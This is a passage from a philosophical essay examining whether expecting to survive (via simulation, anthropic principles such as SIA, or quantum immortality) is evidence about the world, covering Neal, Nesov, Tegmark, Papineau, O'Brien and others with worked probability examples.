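### Whose survival?

If Ada is simulated, the civilisation that survived is the one running the simulation, and hers may have no future. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that simulating a large future would take a great deal of computing power, so simulated people are much less likely to have one.

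To see the effect on Ada's own prospects, suppose that the original Ada has an even chance of living another 500 years if her civilisation survives, and no chance if it dies out. Before she thinks about simulations, her chance is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. Now suppose that one simulated Ada in a thousand is still alive after 500 years, because most simulations end sooner. Under SIA she has a 9.2% chance of being the original, in which case her chance of living that long is still 5%, and a 90.8% chance of being simulated:

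0.092 × 0.05 + 0.908 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0055

Her credence that a civilisation survived has risen from 10% to 91.7%, while her chance of living another 500 years has fallen from 5% to about 0.55%. That chance would rise only if more than 5% of simulated Adas lived that long. Their creators might keep them running out of kindness, but the argument from numbers gives no reason to think so.

*Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator (2025)* describes a refinement by Brian Eggleston that makes the same separation. A civilisation cannot simulate itself, so whether we are simulated depends on whether earlier civilisations survived, not on our own future. Ada must assume that her civilisation resembles those earlier ones before she can treat their survival as some evidence about its chances.

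Some favourable conditions are more likely than others to carry over from the simulators' world to the simulation. If alignment is easy as a matter of logic, it is also easy inside an accurate simulation. So if civilisations survive mainly where alignment is easy, and then run many simulations, a follower of SIA has a reason to think alignment is easy, even if her own simulation will soon be shut down. A lucky election or a well-timed chip shortage in the simulators' history does not give her the same reason to expect one in hers.

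The update works even if none of the simulated people is the same person as the original Ada, as long as she cannot tell which of them she is. Whether she survives, though, depends on who counts as the same person. If a person is just a pattern of information, a simulated Ada whose world stops tomorrow might count the original's long life as her own. But someone who thinks that exact copies are one person may also refuse to count them as a hundred observers, and then SIA gives Ada no reason to move from 10%.

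### Why not let the numbers decide?

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson argues against the principle that you should divide your credence equally among the people you might be. He considers five readings of Bostrom's version and finds that two are false, two do not lead to Bostrom's conclusion, and the fifth does so only with a further assumption that we have no reason to accept. Some critics of the principle would say that a real person who sees a tree has evidence that a simulated one lacks, even if the two experiences feel the same. If so, Ada can tell that she is the original and can leave the simulated people out of her calculation. Newer versions of the argument try to use weaker assumptions. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) offers one that he says overcomes some objections to Bostrom's, and examines how far it depends on assuming that people whose experiences feel the same have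 the same evidence.

The more common reason for rejecting SIA is that it gives too much weight to the number of observers. In Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times more observers than the other. They are about to test which is right when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

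The simulation case has the same feature. Suppose Ada gives simulated people only a 1% chance of being conscious, and doesn't count them as observers if they aren't. With 99 simulations, her credence in survival rises from 10% to 18%. With a trillion, it rises to almost 100%, although she has no better evidence about consciousness or her civilisation's prospects. Carlsmith is prepared to accept results like the philosopher's because he thinks SSA has worse ones, but he admits that SIA has trouble with infinity. An agent who follows SIA plausibly becomes certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers with exactly her evidence. If there are infinitely many Adas in favourable worlds and infinitely many in unfavourable ones, she can no longer get a credence by dividing one number by the other.

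## The case that an expectation of surviving is not evidence

Simulated copies, earlier lives and weighted lifetimes are all attempts to find something in Ada's situation that could be evidence for F. A sceptic thinks the search is unnecessary, because Ada's expectation of surviving comes from her other beliefs and she has learned nothing new that could make her revise them. This argument does not depend on any view about quantum mechanics or how to count observers.

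### One belief counted twice

A coherent person, whose credences obey the rules of probability, cannot choose P(S) independently of her other beliefs. The law of total probability fixes it:

P(S) = P(F) × P(S given F) + P(not F) × P(S given not F)

On the stranger's figures, this is the 5% from the opening section. Suppose Ada has followed the research closely and gives F a probability of 60%, which makes her chance of surviving 30%. She notices that 30% is a remarkably good chance of living to 540, and that people have such a chance only where medicine can stop ageing, so she raises her probability for F to 80%. Her chance of surviving is now 40%, which seems an even better reason to believe in the medicine. Repeating this reasoning brings her probability for F to 100%.

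Her first step was the mistake. She calculated the 30% from her 60% and the two survival chances, so using it to support the 60% counts the laboratory evidence twice. Someone who expects a picnic to go ahead because the forecast is dry would make the same mistake by treating that expectation as further evidence that it won't rain.

The law also works in the other direction:

P(F) = P(F given S) × P(S) + P(F given not S) × P(not S)

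On the stranger's figures, this is 99.8% × 5% + 5.3% × 95%, or 10% again. The original 10% already included the 99.8%, along with the 5.3% credence in F if she dies.

Other people can learn from Ada's expectation. If the stranger knows that she is a good judge of medical research and hears that she gives herself a 30% chance, he can work out that she gives F about 60%, and he may raise his own credence in F. Her estimate reflects evidence that she has already taken into account but he has not.

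### Five sleepers who are half sure

If an expectation can tell you anything about the world, it depends on where the expectation came from. Before going to bed, the man who guessed a digit of π had a 10% credence in his guess and a 10.7% chance of waking up. Here are five ways he might become 50% confident of waking:

| Why he is 50% confident | Credence in his guess |
|---|---|
| He half remembers the digit from school | 49.6% |
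| A witness who is right 89.3% of the time says he will live | 46.7% |
| He learns that the killer bungles 44% of his jobs | 10% |
| He gives 44% credence to a theory on which he survives either way | 10% |
| He hopes so | 10% |

The memory is evidence about the digit. It has already raised his credence in the guess, and his better chance of waking follows from that, so he has no further update to make. What the witness said is independent evidence, because the witness would probably have said something different to a man who had guessed wrong. The killer's incompetence means he might survive even a wrong guess, but it has no bearing on whether he guessed wrong.

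If a theory guarantees his survival, expecting to survive is no evidence that he guessed right, because he would survive a wrong guess too, just as he would if the killer were incompetent. Hope is no evidence either, because he would have hoped just as much after any other guess. Hope does not even justify the 50%, and if he wants his credences to be coherent, he should go back to 10.7%.

Ada's expectation was supposed to come from optimism about medicine (the memory), her temperament (the hope) or a theory of physics (the guarantee). Only something like the witness would give her a reason to raise F above the level her beliefs about medicine already support.

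### When the news is uncertain

Ordinary conditioning applies when you become certain of S. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that changes your credence in S without making you certain:

new P(F) = P(F given S) × new P(S) + P(F given not S) × new P(not S)

The second term is zero for the sleeper, because everyone who dies guessed wrong. His new credence in the guess is therefore 0.934 times his new credence in waking. If he becomes 50% confident of waking, his credence in the guess rises to 46.7%. If he stays at 10.7%, it stays at 10%.

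This could save a modest version of the ordinary update, for people who are fairly confident of surviving but not certain, only if they did not derive the new P(S) from their other beliefs. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides conditioning into two stages. In the first, the probability of the evidence changes without being derived from other beliefs, as when you glimpse something in poor light. Only the second stage is an inference. The encyclopedia's current entry likewise applies the rule to evidence you have just received. Ada inferred her confidence in S from her confidence in F, so the first stage never took place.

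Jeffrey's rule also assumes rigidity, which means that P(F given S) and P(F given not S) stay fixed while P(S) changes. The witness's report meets this condition because it covers only whether the sleeper will live. Among the futures in which the sleeper lives, the share with a right guess is still 93.4%. The case of the incompetent killer violates rigidity, because many more wrong guessers survive and that share drops to 20%. Anyone who kept using 93.4% would put P(F) at 46.7%, when the correct answer is 10%. If the sleeper becomes certain of a theory that protects him either way, the share drops to 10%.

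Philosophers disagree about how far to trust the rule even when rigidity holds. One argument for it is that a person who handles uncertain evidence in any other way would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, replies that the rule can still foreseeably go wrong over a series of uncertain observations, even if none of them is misleading. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) try to derive the principles of Bayesian reasoning from the aim of making one's beliefs as accurate as possible, and find that Jeffrey's rule follows only if they assume rigidity from the start. For a single witness, though, you can check the rule's answer with Bayes' theorem.

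Suppose the witness is right 99% of the time, both about people who will live and about people who will die. He tells the sleeper, "You will survive."

P(he says so) = 0.99 × 0.107 + 0.01 × 0.893 ≈ 0.115

P(S given that he says so) = 0.99 × 0.107 / 0.115 ≈ 92.2%

new P(F) = 0.934 × 0.922 ≈ 86%

A witness who is wrong once in a hundred times is nearly as good as the infallible genie, who would have raised his credence to 93.4%. A witness who is right 90% of the time raises it to 48%, one who is right 75% of the time raises it to 25%, and one who tosses a coin leaves it at 10%. The witness must be reliable about players who will die as well as those who will live. A kind nurse who tells every player that he will live is right about all the survivors, but she gives them no evidence about π.

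### Only what you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes conditioning on all of your present evidence and nothing from your future. You include everything you remember and observe, however trivial, but only in the form "somebody with exactly these memories exists", leaving out the indexical fact that this somebody is you. Irrelevant details do not change the result, so you do not have to decide in advance which ones matter.

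In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this gives the thirder's answer. Beauty might wake on Monday to see a fly crawling up the wall, and on Tuesday to see it crawling down. Her exact experience is extremely unlikely on any particular day, but if the coin fell tails she wakes twice, so the experience has two chances to occur and is twice as likely. Neal gets this result without choosing a reference class. Burock complains that anthropic reasoning bypasses established probabilistic methods, and Neal tries to use only those methods.

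Neal tests the answer by giving Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the experimenters wake on both days however the coin lands. When he finds Beauty awake too, he should have a credence of 1/3 in heads, since she was certain to be awake with him after tails but had only an even chance after heads. Beauty has the same information, and Neal sees no reason for her to reach a different conclusion. The same test raises a problem for a sleeper who goes to bed 93.4% sure of his guess, because the friend at his bedside knows everything he knows and is still only 10% sure of it.

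Neal does not discuss anyone who expects to survive, but the rule is easy to apply to such a person. At bedtime, a man with the sleeper's memories exists whether the guess is right or wrong, so the Bayes factor is 1 and his credence is 10%. The next morning, in a single world governed by chance, a man who also remembers waking up is 128 times as likely to exist if the guess was right, so his credence rises to 93.4%. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about the doomsday argument. The chance that somebody exists with your memories and your place in the order of births does not depend on how many people are born after you.

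Present observations can still be evidence about the future. Neal points out that we have seen no aliens, which is a little more likely if civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread. Neal's illustrative calculation starts with an average estimate of 11.1% for one factor that helps a civilisation spread, such as its chance of avoiding self-destruction. Seeing no aliens lowers this estimate to between 9.7% and 8.9%, depending on how much opportunity other species had to reach us. The doomsday argument is far more pessimistic, and in Neal's example it cuts the odds that humanity will colonise the galaxy by a factor of about a thousand.

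The rule gives the sceptic less support in two situations. First, if a favourable future would contain simulations of Ada at forty, it makes somebody with her memories more likely to exist, and Neal accepts that the rule might favour such a future. Second, in an infinite universe, somebody with her memories is certain to exist whichever theory is true, so the rule cannot be used to distinguish between theories. The same applies to the sleeper if every outcome occurs in some branch. A man with his waking memories then exists whether he guessed right or wrong, so his probability stays at 10% even after he wakes. Neal's interim advice is to ignore infinity, as everyone does in daily life, but an immortalist is unlikely to accept this because the whole immortalist argument depends on a universe of this kind.

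### A thousand heads in a row

Vladimir Nesov's 2012 forum post, *No Anthropic Evidence*, is about what you can learn from a danger you have escaped. Someone tosses a coin without showing you the result and loads a gun if it lands tails. You then toss your own coin. If it lands heads, you go on to the next round and toss again. If it lands tails, the gun's trigger is pulled, and you die if it is loaded and go free if it is not. You may quit at any time, but if you do, you have a 75% chance of being shot on the way out. The question is whether you should quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

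Nesov argues that a player who has seen only heads has no evidence that her gun is loaded, because a loaded gun does not make heads any more likely. If 400 players have a loaded gun and 400 have an empty one, about 100 in each group will toss heads twice running. A player who sees two heads should therefore still think her gun is equally likely to be loaded or empty, and the same is true after 1,000 heads. She might infer that the gun is loaded because any tail would then have killed her, which would explain why she has seen only heads. In that case she should quit, since a tail will come up eventually. But because the heads are not evidence of a loaded gun, she should keep playing, with a 50% chance of dying instead of 75%.

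Nesov concludes that the possibility of having died does not in itself affect what you can infer from the observations you made. It matters only if it changed the probability of those observations, for instance if a loaded gun somehow biased the coin. Survival can still be evidence. As a commenter points out, if you knew only that you had survived 1,000 tosses, and not how they fell, you should be almost certain that the gun was empty.

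Nesov writes about past dangers, but the sceptic can extend the argument to future ones. Ada's observations so far are the same whether or not she eventually dies of old age, except for any signs of medical progress, which she has already taken into account.

One commenter thinks the conclusion changes if many worlds is true, the hidden coin is ordinary, and the player's own coin is quantum. After two tosses, a player with an empty gun has four surviving versions, one of which saw two heads. A player with a loaded gun has only one survivor, who certainly saw two heads. So after two heads, the commenter gives the gun a 4/5 chance of being loaded, and would want to quit long before the thousandth toss. This calculation rescales within each hypothesis, moving all the weight of the branches where a loaded gun killed the player to the branch where the player survived. Nesov's answer keeps that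 weight on the branches where the player died.

### Working out the digit before bed

The sleeper's 10% credence in his guess at the digit of π conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore know the digit. But the sleeper has not done the calculation, so as far as he knows, it could be any of the ten digits. Neal allows for this kind of uncertainty and says that readers may replace the coin in a thought experiment with the question of whether the 1,341,735th digit of π is even or odd.

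Waking up, like the genie's answer, can change his credence in the digit, because what the killer does depends on the digit. His confidence at bedtime is not evidence about the digit, because he would be equally confident if he had guessed any other.

A player can also check his guess before anybody is in danger. The tenth digit of π after the decimal point is 5. If all the players calculate it before they fall asleep, the nine in ten who guessed wrong find out while everybody is still alive, so no selection effect can explain their mistake. An immortalist could reply that he expects only to be among those who wake up tomorrow, but he was using that expectation to predict what he would find if he did the calculation tonight.

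Neal's own rule sometimes has an uncomfortable influence on judgements about mathematical questions. In one of Neal's examples, you calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has about 1,000 Earth-like planets, then redo the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. Since either calculation could be mistaken, you think the two answers are equally likely. But a billion planets make it a million times more likely that somebody with your memories exists, so the rule raises the odds on the second answer by a factor of a million before you have checked it. Neal admits that this seems presumptuous, and suggests that the effect would be weaker if something limited how common observers could be. Even in this example, the evidence is that a person with certain memories exists now, which doesn't include whether she will live for another 500 years.

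### Hunches and guarantees

The sceptic has to concede that people often have good evidence they cannot put into words. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is about to get worse before she can say what she has noticed. Jeffrey's rule suits such cases well because it can be applied to the new credence without stating what caused it. If Ada's confidence in S is a hunch of this kind, it could be a real reason to raise her credence in F.

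To use her hunch as evidence, Ada needs to know how often people who won't live for 500 years have the same feeling. The nurse's colleagues can compare the nurse's hunches with what happened to her patients, but Ada can't check hers this way because nobody has lived for 500 years. Suppose 60% of people who will live that long feel as Ada does, and 40% of people who won't. On the stranger's figures, her feeling then raises the probability of F from 10% to about 12%. Even this small rise assumes that something about her today is connected with whether she will be alive in 500 years, and if she could identify it, she could examine it directly.

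The immortalist can instead reply that he has not counted anything twice, because he derives his confidence from a claim about experience, not from his beliefs about π or medicine. In the comments under Miller and Turchin's post, Nesov argues that once we know there are branching worlds, there is nothing more to learn about quantum immortality. Turchin answers that quantum immortality is the claim that he will always observe a next moment. This is stronger than saying that many worlds is true and that some branch will always contain a person like him, since someone could accept both and still deny that the survivor would be themselves. Nesov replies that a theory of rational decision can do without the first-person perspective, just as a chip designer can do without the taste of good cheese, even though the taste is real.

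If Turchin is right about this, he is not double counting, because his reasons for setting P(S) to 1 don't depend on what he believes about π. But those reasons would be just as good if he had guessed wrong, so the probability that he guessed right stays at 10%, as it does for the sleeper whose theory protects him either way. To reach 93.4%, he would need grounds for his certainty that he would probably have lacked after a wrong guess, like those of the man with the witness.

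## Whether anyone may be certain of surviving

If a man's theory implies that he will survive whether his guess about π is right or wrong, he learns nothing about π from it, but he might still be entitled to be certain that he will wake. Much of the debate assumes this certainty. Without it, neither the sleeper nor Ada is guaranteed to survive, so there is no guaranteed survival to explain by medicine or luck.

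Mark O'Brien defends certainty of surviving, with reservations, in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the 2025 preprint that is the source of the terms "immortalist" and "mortalist". Since October 2025, its archive record has listed it as accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese*. No journal version or published reply seems to have appeared yet.

### Ten clicks

The immortalist argument has changed little since Squires described his game of Russian roulette, in which only a living player can find out the result. Tegmark (1998), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, turns this game into an experiment that could distinguish the many-worlds interpretation from its rivals. A special gun measures the spin of a particle each time somebody pulls the trigger. It fires a bullet if the spin is down and only clicks if the spin is up. The two outcomes have equal branch weight.

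The experimenter first points the gun at a sandbag while her assistant pulls the trigger ten times. She hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks, as every interpretation of quantum mechanics predicts. Then she puts her head in front of the barrel and has him pull the trigger ten more times. If only one result of each measurement occurs, she should expect to hear a click or two at best, and then nothing. Tegmark says that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, she will hear clicks "with 100% certainty", because exactly one version of her is left to hear anything after each round, and the gun acts too fast for any version to notice a bullet coming. In his view, the ordinary rule that turns branch weights into probabilities does not apply to her, because probabilities mean nothing to a dead observer. The rule still applies to the assistant, who finds her dead in branches that hold 1,023/1,024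 of the total weight.

David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture published in 2004, after his death. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his reason for never expecting to experience being dead: "there is no such experience". On this view, you divide your expectations by weight among only those future branches where you will have experiences. Suppose you will be in Paris in branches with 60% of the weight, in Rome in branches with 30%, and dead in the remaining 10%. You should then expect Paris with probability 2/3 and Rome with probability 1/3.

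*Expecting Immortality* argues that even on Lewis's view, you can expect to be dying. If you split like an amoeba and somebody shoots one of your successors before he wakes, you have only the other successor's life to look forward to. But if he wakes and sees the bullet coming, half of your expectations should go to seeing the bullet, and then to nothing more.

Mallah calls the step from many worlds to certain survival a fallacy, and also objects that an immortal should expect to be very old. According to Mallah, Everett himself believed in certain survival, possibly as early as 1957. Everett's biographers disagree about that.

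### The person who has not played yet

Mortalists accept that some version of the player lives. Papineau (2003), in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, explains why this should not comfort her. He takes his example from Peter Lewis (not David Lewis). Somebody invites you to spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with poison, depending on whether an atom decays. If you refuse, you risk a painful punishment that will not kill you. Peter Lewis argues that many worlds implies you should get in, because every successor you have will come out unharmed.

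Papineau replies that this depends on whether you count only what happens to your successors or every outcome, including those that leave you without a successor. Suppose you value your ordinary life at 100, life with the risk of punishment at 90 and death at 0. If you count only successors, the box is worth 100, which is more than 90, so you should get in. If you count every branch, it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is less than 90, so you should refuse. Many worlds does not require you to count only successors, and counting every branch gives the same advice as ordinary thinking about chance.

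One reason to count only successors might be that nothing matters except experience, so a branch where you have none is neither good nor bad. Papineau answers that people can reasonably care whether a secret garden will flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a future with your experiences is good, a future without them is worse, even if you assign it a value of zero.

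Papineau mainly objects to Peter Lewis's claim that you should give survival a probability of 100% before you get into the box. He calls this premature renormalisation, which means rescaling the probabilities too early. A survivor who climbs out after an hour is in a branch where the atom did not decay, and should be certain of having survived. But the person deciding whether to get in has not reached that branch. She dies in branches that carry half the total weight, so her probability of survival is 50%.

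*Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell*, a forum post, makes the same point with an imaginary pill that causes violent diarrhoea and also makes anyone who takes it believe that taking it was a good idea. Everybody who has taken the pill recommends it, but that is no reason for you to take it. The survivor's confidence is just as poor a guide for somebody still outside the box. She has a better reason for her confidence than the pill-taker does, because she has survived, but she did not have that reason before she entered the box.

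O'Brien objects that Papineau assumes what he needs to show. In a single world governed by chance, you have an objective 50% probability of dying, but on the many-worlds interpretation both outcomes certainly happen, and the theory supplies only branch weights. The two sides disagree about whether those weights should guide your expectations when some branches contain no successor.

Papineau can answer that nobody has a deeper justification for matching expectations to chances in a single world either. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), he argues that many worlds accounts for probability rather better than the orthodox view does. In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), Tappenden treats relative branch weight as objective probability and thinks it unnecessary to derive the probability rule from the rest of the theory. Peter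 Lewis himself accepts that someone betting on the cat from outside the box should use the ordinary odds. It would be strange if the same atom had different odds for her once she climbed in. I see no independent reason why it would, though this isn't a proof.

Papineau allows one way of avoiding the risk. On some versions of quantum theory, conscious minds are needed to divide the world into branches. In that case, there might be no branch without a mind in it, and so no branch in which you are dead and unobserved. But Peter Lewis does not rely on such a theory, and it would offer little comfort because, as Papineau points out, it would imply that an action likely to destroy all sentient life is not dangerous.

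### Nobody experiences death in a single world either

According to the immortalist argument, you should never expect death because you cannot experience being dead. David Wallace objects that this reasoning should apply equally in a single world governed by chance, since nobody there experiences being dead either. Yet someone in that world with a 50% chance of drinking poison plainly should not be certain of surviving.

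O'Brien thinks Wallace's objection misses a difference between the two cases. In a single world, the person who drinks the poison has no successor, and her experience ends. If there are many worlds, somebody who remembers being her survives in some branch, so her experience continues there. The immortalist relies on this continuation as well as on the fact that nobody experiences death. The reply answers Wallace's objection as O'Brien reports it, and O'Brien notes that Wallace does not claim his argument is conclusive. But mortalists already agree that the successor exists, so O'Brien still has to show that the drinker may disregard the branches where she has none.

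Sean Carroll argues that no one is entitled to be certain of surviving. Many people dread sudden death for its own sake, and the branches in which they die are as much a part of their future as the branches in which they live. He also compares survival to a bet. If you lose a dollar, it is little comfort that another version of you has won a million, because the two of you are different people once the branches have separated. Similarly, a survivor's good luck does not compensate the versions of her who died.

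O'Brien replies that this is a judgement about what to care about, on which reasonable people can differ. His immortalist ignores the branches without her only when she considers benefits and harms that depend on her own experience, so she can still care about bereaved families. David Deutsch and Wallace have argued that a rational agent in branching worlds must weigh outcomes by branch weight. O'Brien thinks their argument doesn't settle the matter, because it shows how to weigh outcomes only once you have decided which ones count, and the immortalist denies that oblivion counts in calculations about her own experience.

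O'Brien says that to rule that out, a mortalist must hold that some ways of valuing the future are objectively irrational. He considers this a drawback for philosophers such as Carroll and Wallace, who like many worlds because it describes reality with very few basic assumptions. The drawback seems minor, because most people already think it irrational to ignore next Tuesday's pain merely because it will happen on a Tuesday, and they don't need an elaborate theory of value to think so.

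O'Brien tells a story to make the immortalist attitude more attractive. Decades from now, a new kind of fusion reactor supplies nearly all of humanity's energy. After more than twenty years of use, physicists discover that the reactors should be causing vacuum decay so often that everybody can expect to die within five minutes. At first the mortalists are terrified. But the world looks safe year after year, shutting down the reactors would cause famine and war, and most people eventually become immortalists. O'Brien suggests that if no fact decides between the two attitudes, people have some reason to prefer the one they could live with in the long run.

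The difficulty is that only survivors are left to consult. O'Brien acknowledges that the great majority of a mortalist's successors in this story are dead and have no preferences. He also says immortalism wins for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because it has the better argument. The people in his story are like those who have taken the pill.

### What will happen, and where you will be

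O'Brien thinks the two sides often talk past each other because "What should I expect?" can mean two things. What he calls the objective question is "What should I expect to happen?" Branch weights answer this question, including when it is about somebody's death. What he calls the subjective question is "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" He reads this as a question about what a successor of yours should expect to experience, given that you will have successors somewhere. Branches without successors are relevant only to the objective question.

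He compares it to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Where you would live without a child is irrelevant to that question. Some numbers show what follows from this comparison. Suppose a couple think they have an 80% chance of living in a house with a garden if they have a child, and a 10% chance if they don't. They give themselves a 20% chance of having a child. Their overall chance of a garden is:

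0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

A child of theirs would probably have a garden to play in, but this is no reason for the couple to raise their own estimate above 24%.

Ada's position is much the same. F is a claim about what medicine will achieve, so it belongs to the objective question. Ada and the stranger, who expects her to die, can both agree that anyone who remembers being Ada 500 years from now will almost certainly live in a world where medicine stopped ageing, and still give F a probability of 10%. Accepting O'Brien's account of the disagreement therefore does not yet give an immortalist a reason to change his credence in F.

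Even the answer to the conditional question may not favour F. O'Brien's condition is only that Ada will have successors somewhere. If the success of medicine depends on quantum events that have not happened yet, some of her branches will contain the treatment and others will not, and 99.8% of the weight in which she survives will be in branches with the treatment. But if F is true in all her branches or in none, as with the sleeper's guess about π, she will have successors either way, and assuming that she has them leaves the probability of F at 10%.

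### What a survivor can conclude

Suppose the player has now heard ten clicks with her head in front of the gun. She began 50% confident in many worlds and 50% confident in a single world governed by chance. Should she now be more confident in many worlds?

Tegmark says yes. In a single world she had a 1 in 1,024 chance of hearing ten clicks, whereas on many worlds she was certain to hear them:

P(many worlds given ten clicks) = 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/1,024) = 99.9%

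The forum post *Holy Bayesian Multiverse, Batman!* does a similar calculation for Batman, whom the Joker has tied to a machine that has a chance of killing him every ten seconds. The Joker's credence does not change when Batman survives, because the Joker is equally unlikely to see this on either theory. Tegmark likewise concludes that his experimenter can convince herself that many worlds is true but can never convince anybody else.

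Papineau denies that the player can convince even herself that the many-worlds theory is true. When a physicist measures a particle and finds spin up, the theory guarantees that some version of him will see that result, but not that he will be that version. The player likewise learns that she is the survivor, which is more than learning that there is one. Her being the survivor was no more likely under many worlds than in a single world.

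A commenter on the Batman post finds a different fault in the calculation. We could ask how likely Batman was to survive, or how likely he was to find himself alive given that he is there to find anything. The post uses the second probability for many worlds and the first for a single world. The player's possible answers are therefore:

| What she counts as her evidence | Probability on many worlds | Probability in a single world | Credence in many worlds, starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
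|---|---|---|---|---|
| She in particular survived (Papineau) | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 50% | 1% |
| She is alive, given that she is there to ask | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| There is a survivor (Tegmark's figures) | 1 | 1/1,024 | 99.9% | 91.2% |

O'Brien's argument that "I am on the survivor's branch" is a tautology seems to belong in the second row. A tautology is just as true in a single world, so it cannot favour many worlds. To reach 99.9%, the player has to rely on the fact that a survivor exists. That choice of evidence is respectable and resembles Neal's rule of conditioning only on the existence of somebody with your memories.

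But it supports more than Tegmark wanted. Another commenter on the Batman post points out that you could improve a single-world theory by adding more worlds. If there are a million separate worlds, with ordinary chance and one player in each, about 977 players will hear ten clicks. Someone is then almost certain to survive, without any quantum branching. And if it only matters that somebody has a particular experience, the experimenter did not need to risk her life. The exact series of bangs and clicks she heard while the gun was aimed at the sandbag also had a 1 in 1,024 chance in a single world, and under many worlds some version of her was certain to hear it. She could therefore have been 99.9% sure of many worlds before she moved her head in front of the gun.

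O'Brien would reply that she could have heard a different series when the gun was aimed at the sandbag, but only clicks when it was aimed at her head. An older dispute about the origin of the universe also concerns whether this difference matters.

### Why this universe?

The constants of physics appear to be finely tuned, meaning that almost any significant change to them would have made life impossible. Some philosophers and physicists explain this by supposing that a great many universes exist with different constants. A few of these universes would be bound to permit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those few.

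Roger White objected in 2000 that this explains the wrong fact. If each universe has a one in a million chance of permitting life and there are ten million universes, at least one almost certainly permits life. But we have observed that this universe permits life, and the chance of that is still one in a million. White says that we must use our most specific evidence, just as Papineau says that the player must not replace "I survived" with "somebody survived".

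O'Brien concludes that either both objections succeed or both fail. This is awkward for mortalists, because Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all suggested that a multiverse explanation of fine-tuning is viable. He argues that if they reject the player's reasoning, they should give up that explanation too.

A mortalist might argue that the two cases differ. The player existed before the first shot, so she can take her existence for granted and ask how likely she was to survive, whereas nobody existed before the constants of physics took their values. O'Brien accepts that this reply is natural, but he thinks it depends on what makes the later person the same as the earlier one.

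O'Brien considers three accounts of what happens to a person when the world branches. Derek Parfit holds that there is no deep fact about which successor is you, and that what matters is that their memories and character continue yours. Theodore Sider holds that "I" refers to a person at a moment, and that you are related in the right way to both successors, although they are not related in that way to each other. David Lewis holds that there were two people from the beginning, exactly alike until the branches separated. O'Brien argues that the player can discover by surviving which person she was all along only if Lewis's account is right. But then two people who were alike in every physical and psychological respect must have differed in who they were, a bare difference that philosophers call a haecceity. O'Brien thinks Papineau's argument needs a haecceity, but Carroll has explicitly rejected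 any "mystical essence" of this kind.

The mortalist can perhaps avoid this by starting with the assistant. He was going to live whatever the gun did, so when he sees the player alive after ten rounds, he learns that he is in one of the rare branches where she survived. O'Brien accepts that people can learn such facts about their location without having a haecceity. The assistant had the same small chance of seeing her alive on both theories, so he stays at 50%. He can tell the player everything he has seen. If she remains at 99.9%, she must explain why the same facts support a different conclusion for her. The sleeper had the same problem with the friend at his bedside. O'Brien's distinction between what is informative for the assistant and what is trivial for the player describes the disagreement without showing that she is right.

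### A hat that never comes

Another objection is that quantum immortality adds to the many-worlds interpretation a guarantee of experiencing survival. One critic in a forum discussion argues that this guarantee is an extra hypothesis about how the world works, and that its complexity gives it a very low prior probability.

To show how arbitrary quantum immortality is, the critic invents a rule called quantum Fedoralessness. Suppose a quantum coin gives you a fedora half the time, and you can experience only the branches in which you don't get one. If you have never had a fedora, everything you have seen fits this rule. If you give it a prior of one in a million and then get no fedora in ten tosses, the Bayes factor of 1,024 raises your credence to only about 0.1%. The same numbers apply to quantum immortality after ten clicks, if it is a separate hypothesis with the same prior.

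A defender in the discussion replies that death differs from receiving a hat. After ten tosses, 1,023 of the 1,024 versions of you are wearing fedoras and can say so, whereas the dead versions of the player can't say anything. The defender adds, correctly, that many worlds implies a surviving version without any extra rule. But this doesn't establish the critic's extra hypothesis, that you may be certain of being that survivor.

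The defender also thinks that a long enough run of luck would be convincing. If 1,000 people play ten rounds, one of them will probably survive by chance, but the defender says that if everybody on Earth played thirty rounds, there would be only a 1% chance of a survivor. That figure is far too low, because each player's chance of surviving thirty rounds is about one in a billion, so seven or eight out of eight billion players would live. It would take about forty rounds to bring the chance of any survivor below 1%.

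A different objection follows from Nesov's view that there is nothing more to learn once you know the branches. On that view, quantum immortality would not be a further claim about the world, so it would not need a low prior. A commenter on the Batman post supports this by arguing that, although somebody remembers being you in one branch and nobody does in another, no "thread of identity" runs from you into the first branch and makes it the one you will experience. The commenter adds that if you want somebody to have a wildly improbable experience, such as hearing ten clicks in a row, then under many worlds such a person already exists, and killing the others makes no difference to that.

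An immortalist can accept all this and still care only about the branches where somebody remembers being him. O'Brien's view on the forward-looking question is close to this, since he thinks that without haecceities or objective facts about value there may be no right answer. But this attitude cannot be the certainty that the sleeper or Ada started with, because nobody can learn a digit of π by deciding which futures to care about.

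### Slow deaths and distant copies

O'Brien limits his defence to deaths that happen at the moment of branching. When there is a delay, as after a possible dose of radiation, a person may wonder whether she is already in a branch where she will die, and she seems to have no right to be certain that she is not. The philosopher Charles Sebens argues that ordinary odds apply however brief the delay, because for a while there are several versions of her and only some will live. A commenter on *timeless quantum immortality* likewise argues that nothing keeps you out of a doomed state, and that once you are in one, you will either get very lucky or die.

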